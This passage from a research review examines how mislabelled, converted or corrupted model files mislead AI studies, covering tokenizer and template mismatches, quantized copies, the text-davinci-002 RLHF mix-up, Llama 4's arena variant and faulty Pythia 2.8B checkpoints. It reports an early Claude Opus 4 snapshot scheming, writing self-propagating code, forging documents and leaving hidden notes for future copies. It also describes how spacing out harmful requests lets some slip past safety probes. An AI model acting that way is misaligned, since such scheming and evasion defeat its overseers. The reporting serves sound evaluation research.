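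A copy with the right weights can still format conversations incorrectly. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two ways of preparing the same conversation for Llama 2. The training tool Axolotl tokenizes each piece of the conversation and then joins the pieces, while the Hugging Face template joins the text before tokenizing it. The second token is 518 with Axolotl and 29961 with the template. Both decode to an opening square bracket, because the tokenizer has one number for a bracket after a space and another for a bracket with no space before it. A model fine-tuned with Axolotl and then run with the official template would receive a token that was never in that position during fine-tuning. Printing the text would not reveal the difference, so a researcher has to compare the token numbers.

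Sometimes the official template is the wrong choice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned official Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They kept the supplied templates for Llama and Qwen. OLMo's template had special handling for written-out reasoning, which their training examples didn't contain, so they overrode that part to make the training and testing formats match. Re-running only the test with OLMo's standard template would recreate the mismatch.

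The clearest evidence on refusals concerns the system prompt, which some templates insert. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused far fewer harmless questions without Meta's original prompt, so a copy whose template dropped that prompt would appear much less cautious. They tested only the prompt's effect, and an error in a bracket or an end-of-turn marker could have a much smaller effect or a larger one.

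Templates can also complicate comparisons within a study. Schwarz's main probes read plain requests with no template or special tokens. On 70 pairs of requests, their AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one) was between 0.701 and 0.812 for the three smaller models. Another set of probes, which used each model's template, scored between 0.945 and 0.974. The second set also used different reference data and a different way of combining activations, and Schwarz does not attribute the gain to any one of these changes.

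### Quantized copies

Many mirrors exist to offer a quantized version that fits on a smaller machine. Publishers usually defend such a copy by showing that its benchmark scores are close to the original's. Dutta and colleagues challenged that defence in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) by counting "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two kinds of flip, so if 5% of answers go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of answers have flipped. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models often behaved noticeably differently from the originals even when their accuracy was similar.

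The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Of all requests, a quantized copy could refuse 5% that the original answers and answer 5% that the original refuses, and the overall refusal rate would be the same. This may not affect a study that reports only the rate, but it matters a great deal to one that selects the prompts a model refuses and examines its activations on them.

More recently, Schwarz compared a 16-bit and a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Schwarz put spaces between the characters of harmful requests, or underscores after their letters, and measured how well a probe still detected them. The last two columns give the share of previously detected requests that escaped detection once altered, counting only cases where the model itself could still pick the harmful request out of a pair.

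| Requests | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 4-bit | Escaped, 16-bit | Escaped, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.824 | 0.828 | – | – |
| Spaces added | 0.732 | 0.751 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Underscores added | 0.721 | 0.715 | 33.3% | 29.7% |

The two versions look very similar, but this is only weak evidence that quantization is harmless. Schwarz could not verify that the 4-bit file came from the same revision of the weights as the 16-bit model. The two versions also ran in different software, and each had its own separately fitted probe and threshold. The small differences therefore can't be attributed to quantization, and an effect of rounding could have been cancelled out by an effect of something else. Schwarz recorded the 4-bit file's hash, which identifies the file the study used, but information about which weights it was converted from has to come from the person who converted it.

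Converted files can also carry tokenizer faults. llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers, uses its own file format, GGUF, which stores the tokenizer with the weights. A change to the program titled *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* corrected how Google's Gemma models split up HTML tags and runs of spaces, but the developer warned that it "requires model re-conversion". Users who updated the program but kept their old GGUF files would still have had the fault. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* used GGUF models and gives commits and download dates, so a reader who learns of a conversion bug can work out which results might predate the repair. Researchers who use a hosted model may not know that the host has quantized it.

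### The case for mirrors

Researchers sometimes have good reason to use unofficial copies, most obviously for access. yahma offered the repaired LLaMA to people who had Meta's permission but had lost their files or could not convert them. Without such copies, many of them would have had to convert the weights themselves, and each conversion could have introduced errors, with no public file for others to inspect. The watermark researchers got their weights from the best possible source, but readers can't check their converted files as they can check a public mirror at a fixed commit.

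Mirrors can also preserve evidence. The commit in alpaca-native's settings is traceable because baffo32's duplicate kept the decapoda repository's history. linhvu (2023) copied the same repository to *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf* on 30 May as a single commit, which left out the earlier history, and changed the model and tokenizer settings that day. The two duplicates have almost the same name, but only baffo32's shows that dustydecapod had replaced an unreliable conversion.

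Independent publishers can make repairs when the original uploader does not. Mora's *Fix broken link*, a small edit to the page of another LLaMA copy, shows that the owner created that copy because nobody had merged the many fixes users had proposed to the decapoda repository. Independent publishers can also correct developers' mistakes, such as the missing opening token in Llama 3's official tokenizer. Unsloth includes its own corrections to tokenizers and templates in some of its conversions, and these may reach users before the developer's repair does.

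Although a repaired mirror is often better for new work, it can be the wrong choice for replicating an old experiment, because the original researchers may have used the faulty files. If alpaca-native did keep generating text after finishing its answers, a replication with a corrected and retrained version would give shorter responses and perhaps a lower rate of harmful ones. The replicators would need the old copy to find out why.

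## Models whose labels misstate their training or version

Researchers who get a model from its developer avoid the faults of unofficial copies, but they can still draw wrong conclusions if they misunderstand how the developer trained the model, or if the developer published results from one version and released another.

### text-davinci-002 and the missing reinforcement learning

In 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus, then at the AI company Conjecture, published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", a post since renamed *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It describes mode collapse, a drastic bias towards particular outputs, in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered through its paid service. The post compares that model with davinci, an older base model.

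text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer to "are bugs real?" every time, even at temperature 1. It answered that there is no one answer, and often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before it moved away from the stock answer. Janus also changed words partway through an answer and let the model continue. The continuation usually fit the change and then returned to much the same ending, once word for word.

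RLHF seemed a likely cause. Pretraining penalises overconfidence, so a base model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well, so a model can give its best-scoring answer every time without penalty.

Then several sources told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Janus changed the title, added a correction and apologised in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus recalled talking with dozens of people over several months about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting. A commenter pointed to a new page on OpenAI's site, the "Model index for researchers", which confirmed the correction. OpenAI later took the index down, but an archived copy survives, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) restates the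 relevant entries. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for the model's successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### What survived the correction

FeedME can narrow a model's outputs without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a source model gives answer y with probability q(y), and raters award it the top score with probability a(y). The answers that pass the filter then have the distribution

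p(y) = q(y)a(y) / Σ q(z)a(z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. Fine-tuning on these answers pulls the new model towards p. If half of the source model's answers are hedged and half are blunt, and raters give top marks to 60% of the hedged ones and 20% of the blunt ones, 75% of the surviving answers will be hedged. Sampling from a model that has learned this mixture and filtering again raises the share to 90%, and a third round raises it to 96%.

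Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher, said the rated samples used to train text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied its narrowness from them, which would make RLHF an indirect cause. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so nobody outside the company could check whether this had happened.

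Janus's observations of text-davinci-002 still hold because they describe what the model did, but the direct explanation for them does not. The claim that fine-tuning of some kind caused the collapse is also weaker than it looks, because davinci and text-davinci-002 differed in their base model as well as their fine-tuning. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a later model that had also trained on billions of lines of source code. Few people outside OpenAI could have known this before the index appeared.

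The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a more direct test of RLHF. When other researchers gave it Janus's random-number prompt, it did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, they found that the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the tuned models. They also retested Janus's story about a lawyer hired by an AI, in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. The old davinci model did the same in 6 of 10 attempts, but they ran those attempts at temperature 0.3, which makes any model's outputs more alike.

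The researchers suggested that RLHF might even protect variety, since it usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and ordinary fine-tuning does not. They tested only a handful of prompts, which is too few to support that conclusion. They also measured variety one token at a time, and a critic pointed out that a model can vary the wording of each sentence and still give every story the same ending. The same critic found that text-davinci-003 wrote much more stereotyped poetry than text-davinci-002. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published soon afterwards, showed that the RLHF-trained version was less well calibrated than the base model.

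Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can cause collapse. Janus cites an OpenAI summarisation model that, after too much training against a reward model, wrote every summary in the same template, with the same misspellings. In another OpenAI experiment, a model rewarded for positive sentiment steered every story towards a wedding party. The second case is evidence about reinforcement learning in general more than about human feedback, because the reward came from a sentiment predictor.

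In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant judged from head-to-head comparisons that the difference between text-davinci-002's tuning and text-davinci-003's was modest. Someone who only wanted to know which model was more useful could have ignored the wrong label, but it invalidated a post about what RLHF does.

### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

The misunderstanding goes back to January 2022, when OpenAI announced its instruction-following models, InstructGPT. The main text of the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), calls RLHF "our core technique", describes the method's three steps, and says that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default on OpenAI's service. The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the same method. A reader would naturally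 conclude that the models on sale had been trained with RLHF.

OpenAI corrected that impression in a footnote to the announcement. It wrote that the models on the service were updated versions made with the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different training method", which a forthcoming publication would describe.

Some critics later called this a lie. They pointed out that the misunderstanding lasted for most of 2022, and one challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly in that time. The defence is that OpenAI never said text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, that the footnote disclosed a difference, and that individual OpenAI researchers later corrected the misunderstanding.

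The footnote makes it hard to call the announcement a lie, but "misleading" is fair. The main text encouraged a false conclusion about the product, and the footnote omitted the fact that the difference was the absence of reinforcement learning, the technique the announcement was about. Janus accepted part of the blame for treating an attractive guess as fact, and may have taken well-informed people's silence as confirmation. A reader who had found the footnote would have known that the training method was uncertain, which was reason enough to keep "due to RLHF" out of a title.

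### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributes the rating, in the same sentence that reports it, to "an experimental chat version", which Meta did not release.

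Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* reports that users soon noticed Maverick behaving very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers in them as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

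LMArena, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), blamed Meta for not making clear that the model was "customized" to please human voters. In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers couldn't tell from the word "Experimental" that they couldn't download this version, and the rest of the announcement used the name of a model they could download.

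The rating of 1417 shows that Meta could tune a Llama 4 model to win votes, but it is not evidence about the downloadable Maverick. It is less clear which model other figures in the announcement describe. Meta reported that "Llama 4" refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, without specifying Maverick or the smaller Scout. Nothing suggests that this figure came from an unreleased version, but anyone studying refusals would need to measure the downloadable models separately.

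Selection can inflate a score even if the company releases the exact model it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site before the Llama 4 release. At the time, some providers could test many versions and disclose only the best result. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The study doesn't establish that Meta's published score was inflated by that much, and real differences between variants would also have affected the choice. Retesting the chosen variant on new votes would remove this bias.

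Arena's rules now address both problems. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a provider that lists a model before its release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. It also treats a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release. Providers may still choose the system prompt, so a model with the same weights could behave differently.

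Entries from 2026 in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* show why exact version names matter. On 24 June Arena removed qwen3.7-plus-preview from its image-understanding leaderboard and added qwen3.7-plus as a separate model. In September it listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its leaderboard for AI agents, and on 19 October it added "DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-20261017" there. A paper that cites the agent score of "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash" could mean either entry. On 12 July Arena restricted the scores of claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards to votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason. The cause could have been a new version of the model or a problem with the earlier votes, so this is not a documented case of a changed model.

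### The o3 preview and the early Claude Opus 4

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also changed between its announcement and its release. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The released o3, which the foundation tested in April 2025, scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that all of its settings used less computation than the preview had.

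The December result still shows that OpenAI had built a system that could score 87.5%, but not what customers could get from o3. The drop in score can't be attributed to product tuning alone, because the amount of computation also changed. OpenAI had also trained the preview on ARC-AGI's public training puzzles.

A similar gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had announced a score above 25% in December, but Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch AI cautioned that OpenAI might have used more computation or a different selection of problems, so differences in testing may explain some of the gap.

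An early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 looked worse in testing than the version later released in May 2025. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the snapshot schemed, meaning it covertly pursued goals against the developer's wishes, at such high rates that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it even internally. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating code, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

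Anthropic published these findings in the model's system card, a report on pre-release testing. It explained that early snapshots had been too willing to follow harmful system prompts, and that it had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. The omission is relevant to Apollo's result because Apollo's tests often used the system prompt to give the model a goal to pursue strongly. After further training, Anthropic concluded from its own tests that the released model did not raise the same concern.

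Apollo's finding therefore applies to that snapshot, and it shows that a model can reach this state during training. Anyone who cites it as a rate of scheming in "Claude Opus 4" is describing a model Apollo had not tested. Anthropic's reassurance is weaker evidence than a repeat of Apollo's tests on the released model would have been, because Anthropic was judging its own product with different tests.

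### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He described it as a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to notice and correct its own mistakes, and reported scores that included 79.7% on the MATH mathematics benchmark. People who downloaded the weights could not reproduce the results. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B on a test of general knowledge, and users who compared the weights reported that they looked like a modified Llama 3.

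Shumer blamed a faulty upload, published new files and gave some testers access to a private endpoint. Artificial Analysis got better results there but could not verify which model was answering. Other users reported that answers from a public endpoint sometimes identified the model as Anthropic's Claude, and suspected that the endpoint was forwarding their questions to Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this and in October published an account with new weights and the testing code. Chaudhary reproduced several of the original scores but found that a bug had inflated others, and put the MATH score at about 70%.

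People still disagree about whether anyone intended to deceive. Chaudhary's later files are better evidence than the announcement because other people can run them, but the files can't show which model produced the September scores or ran behind the endpoint. A researcher who had studied self-correction in the first upload would have been testing weights that their publisher disowned, and would probably have concluded that the training method failed.

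### When is a "base" model mislabelled?

Many alignment experiments compare a base model with its tuned version and attribute the difference to tuning, so the comparison depends on what "base" means. OpenAI's page for *davinci-002*, a base model distinct from text-davinci-002, describes such models as "not trained with instruction following". Developers also use "base" for whichever checkpoint they had before the final tuning began.

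The two meanings stop describing the same models when pretraining includes conversations or instructions. Some of this text is unavoidable, because the web contains interviews, forums and, since late 2022, many answers copied from chatbots. Developers also add some deliberately. They increasingly end pretraining with a stage on selected data, which Meta calls "mid-training" and used in Llama 4 to improve core capabilities and extend the length of text the models could handle. For OLMo 2, this stage included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The resulting model was still released as a base model, with its training data published.

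Such a model is arguably mislabelled because the label can lead to a wrong estimate. Suppose a model would refuse 0% of harmful requests after pretraining on ordinary text, refuses 20% after a stage that includes chat data, and refuses 60% after final tuning. If the checkpoint from the second stage is labelled "base", a researcher who compares it with the finished model will find an effect of 40 percentage points. That figure is correct for the final tuning but 20 points too low as a measure of everything the developer did to make the model refuse.

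On the other hand, "base" has never guaranteed that a model was trained without dialogue, and requiring this would disqualify almost every recent model. The requirement would also be hard to apply because most developers don't publish their pretraining data. Pythia's developers did, but there is some doubt even about that data.

A developer mislabels a model by describing it as having had no instruction training after deliberately giving it some. The label "base" is accurate if it only marks a training stage and the developer discloses what came before, but it doesn't tell researchers enough to use the model as a control without such training. They can still measure what the final tuning added. To measure the effect of all the chat training, they would need a checkpoint from before it began or a second model trained without chat data.

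## The corrupted Pythia 2.8B checkpoints

Researchers need checkpoints from throughout training, and a record of the data used up to each one, to find out when a model acquired a behaviour or which text caused it. EleutherAI, a research group, created the Pythia models to provide both. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe eight model sizes in *Pythia*, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy, with near-identical documents removed.

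Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, saved before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Within both the standard and the deduplicated suite, every model was meant to be trained on the same text in the same order. Differences between sizes in the same suite should therefore come from size, and differences between the two versions of one size should come from duplicated text.

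In February 2026 William Li reported that many of the files for the 2.8-billion-parameter models did not fit this design.

### Five generations of files

Li's post, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compares five generations of the 2.8B repositories on Hugging Face. They exist because EleutherAI renamed the models, retrained them, and published extra copies for GPT-NeoX, its training software. Each generation has a standard repository, named in the table, and a matching one with "deduped" in its name.

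| Generation | Standard repository | State of the standard model | State of the deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b | No fault found | No fault found |
| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost matches the final deduplicated model | No fault found |
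| 5 | pythia-2.8b | Depends on the file (see below) | No fault found |

Most people would download generation 5, since it has the plain name. Its standard repository offered the weights as a single PyTorch file, a single safetensors file, and a safetensors file split into shards. Both single files had generation 4's fault, so they held the same weights at every step. The shards changed from step to step, but at each step they were a copy of the deduplicated model.

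The single files were not exact copies of the final deduplicated model, so Li measured how close they were. Cosine similarity treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of two such lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two models' lists of weights is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was above 0.99 for generation 4's standard model and the final deduplicated model. It was only about 0.43 for the final standard and deduplicated models of generation 2, which came from separate training runs. Generation 4's supposedly standard weights therefore almost certainly came from the deduplicated run. At the time of the audit, none of the ten repositories held a sound copy of the retrained standard model.

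The files loaded normally and had valid hashes, so nothing about them would have alerted a user. EleutherAI's commit history shows that an automated converter added the single safetensors file to the plain-named repository in commit 2a259cd. The EleutherAI page for the file later listed the same hash, so nobody had replaced it by then.

### What the copies do to an experiment

Biderman and colleagues' own measurements show how the fault could mislead researchers. They gave the deduplicated models multiplication problems and compared accuracy on the numbers most common in the training text with accuracy on the least common. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 2.8B model with four worked examples in the prompt. The last two columns show the difference a researcher would expect to find after loading the standard model from each kind of faulty file.

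| Step | Deduplicated model, as measured | "Standard" model, single file | "Standard" model, shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 12.6 | about 66 | 12.6 |
| 39,000 | 33.6 | about 66 | 33.6 |
| 65,000 | 34.4 | about 66 | 34.4 |
| 91,000 | 46.4 | about 66 | 46.4 |
| 117,000 | 66.6 | about 66 | 66.6 |
| 143,000 | 66.0 | about 66 | 66.0 |

If every label returns the same file, the training curve is flat, and the researcher would conclude that the model relied on common numbers almost from the beginning. Testing step 0 would expose the error, since an untrained model can't multiply. A study that began at step 13,000 could easily mistake the flat line for early learning.

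A comparison of the standard and deduplicated models goes wrong in a different way. With the single file, the standard model appears to be 53 points ahead at step 13,000 and the deduplicated model catches up by step 117,000, which looks like evidence that duplicated text speeds up learning. With the shards, the comparison is between a model and itself, so the difference is zero at every step and duplicated text appears to have no effect.

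That null result would not have looked suspicious, because it would have seemed to confirm Biderman and colleagues' earlier report that deduplication had no clear benefit for language modelling.

A researcher's result depended on which files the loading program chose. A preference for safetensors over PyTorch files doesn't determine that choice, because the repository held both a single safetensors file and sharded ones. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) states its loading order as shards, then the PyTorch file, then the single safetensors file. Few papers are this specific, and two groups that both cited "pythia-2.8b, step 13,000" could have measured quite different models.

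### Was the deduplicated model trained on the wrong data?

Li had set out to investigate a different problem. Other researchers, while trying to trace the training data of open models, had found signs that the deduplicated 2.8B model had not been trained on the same text as the other deduplicated Pythias. Most likely, EleutherAI had trained it on the standard Pile by mistake.

To test this, Li took the published step 0 weights from generation 4's uncorrupted deduplicated repository and repeated the beginning of training, once on each version of the Pile. An exact repetition on the right text would reproduce the published checkpoint bit for bit, but Li could not repeat the training exactly because EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs and Li had at most 16. Li instead compared which version of the Pile produced weights closer to the published checkpoint, using both cosine similarity and the L2 distance,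 ‖a − b‖, which is zero for identical weights and grows as they separate.

Every training step processed 1,024 sequences of text. With fewer GPUs, each GPU has to process its share in several batches and add up the gradients before the weights change, which is called gradient accumulation. EleutherAI's run used enough GPUs that each needed only one batch per step.

| GPUs | Batches per GPU | Cosine, standard Pile | Cosine, deduplicated Pile | L2, standard Pile | L2, deduplicated Pile |
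|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.999994 | 0.999992 | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.999992 | 0.999990 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.999984 | 0.999982 | 3.75 | 3.93 |

In every row, training on the standard Pile came closer to the model labelled "deduped". The L2 gap is 0.18 to 0.28. The cosines barely differ, as expected after brief training from the same starting weights, though Li doesn't give the number of steps for these runs.

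The gap is small next to the effect of the equipment, which moved the standard Pile's distance from 3.75 to 2.36. Li relays an explanation from the chatbot Claude that computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in different groups gives slightly different totals, and the differences compound. The number of batches may not fully explain the effect. On 8 GPUs, cutting the number from 32 to 16 lowered the distance from 3.75 to 2.72, but cutting it again to 8 lowered the distance only to 2.69. With 8 batches on 16 GPUs, the distance was 2.36.

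Changing the type of GPU or the method of computing attention moved the distance by at most 0.01, and changing software versions moved it by at most 0.02. These shifts are too small to explain a gap of at least 0.18 that is always in the same direction.

A method that always favoured the standard Pile would have given the same result, so Li ran a control on the 70M deduplicated model, whose training data nobody had questioned. This time the deduplicated Pile came closer, with an L2 distance of 3.89 at step 128, compared with 5.06 for the standard Pile. At step 1,000 the distances were 113.34 and 121.67, and the cosines were 0.933 and 0.922.

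Li also compared the suspect model with the older, separately trained models of generation 2.

| Step | Suspect model and old standard model | Suspect model and old deduplicated model | Old standard and old deduplicated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9943 | 0.9928 | 0.9927 |
| 16,000 | 0.4995 | 0.4761 | 0.4759 |
| 64,000 | 0.3298 | 0.3068 | 0.3671 |
| 143,000 | 0.4565 | 0.4176 | 0.4275 |

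The suspect model was closer to the old standard model than to the old deduplicated model at all four steps. At steps 1,000 and 16,000, it was also almost exactly as similar to the old deduplicated model as the old standard model was, as one would expect if it too had been trained on the standard text. That match disappears later in training, and Li calls the whole comparison an extremely noisy signal.

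Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems right. The experiments show which of two candidates comes nearer to the published weights, but even the nearest run did not match them. Li reports no repeated runs of the same set-up, so how much results vary by chance is unknown, and the control covers only one other model size. A run on 64 GPUs that reproduced even one early checkpoint exactly would settle the question.

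*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) offers some independent support. Its method required knowing which data each checkpoint had been trained on. The study used every available Pythia size except 2.8B, which it excluded because the checkpoints possibly did not match the order of the training data. This warning came 20 months before Li's post. The study describes the last 48,000 steps as a second pass through the data, which fits the deduplicated models, because the standard ones were trained on the Pile only once.

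If Li is right, one of Biderman and colleagues' findings needs rechecking. They reported that after about step 65,000, models of 2.8B parameters and larger did better on questions about things that appeared more often in their training text. They tested the deduplicated models and counted appearances in the text each checkpoint had supposedly been trained on, so the 2.8B counts would come from the wrong text. Terms that are common in one version of the Pile are probably common in the other, so the pattern may well hold. Their comparison of standard and deduplicated training would no longer compare two different training sets at 2.8B, but it still would at the other seven sizes.

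The two faults would also partly cancel out. The shards in the standard repository were copies of the deduplicated model, so if that model was in fact trained on the standard Pile, the shards' label was correct about their training data. A researcher who used only those shards would have had the right kind of model by accident, but one who compared them with the deduplicated repository would still have compared a model with itself.

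### Xun's detection, and three accounts of the fault

Xun (2026) found the corruption while studying, in *Lagged Coupling*, whether a concept that can be read from a model's activations can also be used to steer the model. This matters for safety methods meant to do both. The study used six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each, and rules set in advance required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash. The 2.8B files failed this check, and Xun excluded them before collecting any results from them.

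Using the replacement files, Xun measured how well the 2.8B model's own outputs separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.534 at step 1,000 to 0.968 at step 143,000. Without the rule, the study could have used the cloned files, which would have given the same score at all eight checkpoints. Steering significantly backfired in only 4 of the study's 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and two of those were the 2.8B model at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The clones were copies of a finished model, so this early effect would probably not have appeared in the 2.8B results.

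The rule would catch the single files, which repeat from step to step, but not the shards, which differ from one step to the next. Catching the shards requires comparing them with the deduplicated repository. Even that comparison would miss the single files' resemblance to the final deduplicated model, because weights that are 99% similar have unrelated hashes. Xun describes the replacement as a "verified-healthy pinned revision" but doesn't say which one, so readers can't check whether it came from a standard training run.

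Xun describes Li's post and issue 195 in Pythia's GitHub repository as later confirmation of the discovery, but doesn't say when the discovery was made. The three accounts also disagree on details.

| Account | Date | Description of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 25 February 2026 | Both single files hold the same weights at every step; the shards copy the deduplicated model at the same step |
| GitHub issue 195 | 6 March 2026 | The PyTorch checkpoints are the same from step 0 to step "6300" |
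| Xun | September 2026 | The safetensors and PyTorch files are byte-for-byte copies of each other; the shards copy the deduplicated model at the same step |

Xun's version can't be literally true, because the two formats store the same weights as different bytes. It also describes two files matching each other, but the rule would have detected the same file being identical at different steps. Li's description explains why the rule was triggered, and Xun cites Li for this part, so Xun's wording is probably just loose.

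The GitHub issue's range is harder to explain. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the number may be a typo for 63,000. Either range is narrower than Li's claim of "every checkpoint". EleutherAI had begun repairs by the time Li posted, so the person who filed the issue nine days later may have seen a partly repaired repository. Xun repeats the range as 0–6,300 without comment.

### Faults elsewhere in the suite

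EleutherAI has changed the weights behind Pythia's model names before. On 20 January 2023 it renamed all the models to reflect their total parameter counts, so 2.7B became 2.8B and 13B became 12B. On 31 March it replaced the weights under the new names with retrained models. A script that requested "pythia-1.4b" in February and again in April therefore loaded two different models.

EleutherAI documented this change and kept the old models under names ending in "v0". It had retrained the suite to remove inconsistencies in batch size and in how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. Biderman and colleagues repeated all their analyses on the new models and found no significant change. In its model card, EleutherAI also reports no difference in benchmark performance, but the models could still differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

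Three models in the old suite (160M, 410M and 1.4B) have confusing step labels. They trained on about 4 million tokens per step, twice as many as the others, and EleutherAI says they trained for only 71,500 steps. According to Pythia Paths, a website about the suite, EleutherAI doubled these models' labels so that equal labels would mean equal amounts of text. Their "step1000" checkpoints therefore come after 500 updates. The labels can be used as they are to compare models by the amount of text they were trained on, but they overstate the number of updates for these three by a factor of two.

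Retraining introduced another inconsistency. Pythia Paths reports that the settings for the current 6.9B and 12B models omitted a value that controls the random starting weights, so these two began differently from the smaller ones. The Pythia paper, though, lists a single initialization method for every size. If a trait appears only in the two largest models, size and initialization are both possible causes. The finding about common terms is less likely to be due to initialization, because it also appeared at 2.8B, which was initialized normally.

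Two smaller models added to the suite later, pythia-14m and pythia-31m, were mislabeled. Their names implied the standard Pile, but until late February 2026 their repositories held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. This affected *PolyPythias*, the collection of models trained from different random seeds. Pythia Paths traced the archived PolyPythias results for seed 0 at both sizes to the deduplicated models, whereas the models for seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile. At those sizes, any difference between seed 0 and the rest could come from the data as well as the seed.

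The fault probably didn't create the study's main finding, that training is mostly stable across seeds, because different data should make the runs less alike. The unstable runs the study reported were of the 410M model, which was trained on the correct data.

The 70M deduplicated repository also has a mismatch between branches. EleutherAI's model card says that the step 143,000 checkpoint is identical to the model on the main branch. Pythia Paths found that the two branches' PyTorch files have the same hash but their safetensors files have different hashes. A later conversion could explain this without any change in the weights, but nobody has documented one.

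### Repairs and affected studies

EleutherAI has corrected the 14M and 31M repositories. The standard models now have the plain names, and the old files and their histories are under names ending in "deduped". To repeat an experiment from before the change, a researcher has to request the deduplicated model, even if the original paper doesn't mention deduplication.

The 2.8B repair was still incomplete in October 2026, when Oh and colleagues published their check of the standard repository. Eleven checkpoints, from step 54,000 to step 64,000, were still byte-for-byte copies of step 143,000, and 77 of the 154 labels shared one outdated safetensors file. They reported both faults to EleutherAI, used step 65,000 in place of step 64,000, and read step 32,000 from its PyTorch file. They looked for repeated files only within each repository, so this check alone could not have detected shards copied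 from the deduplicated model.

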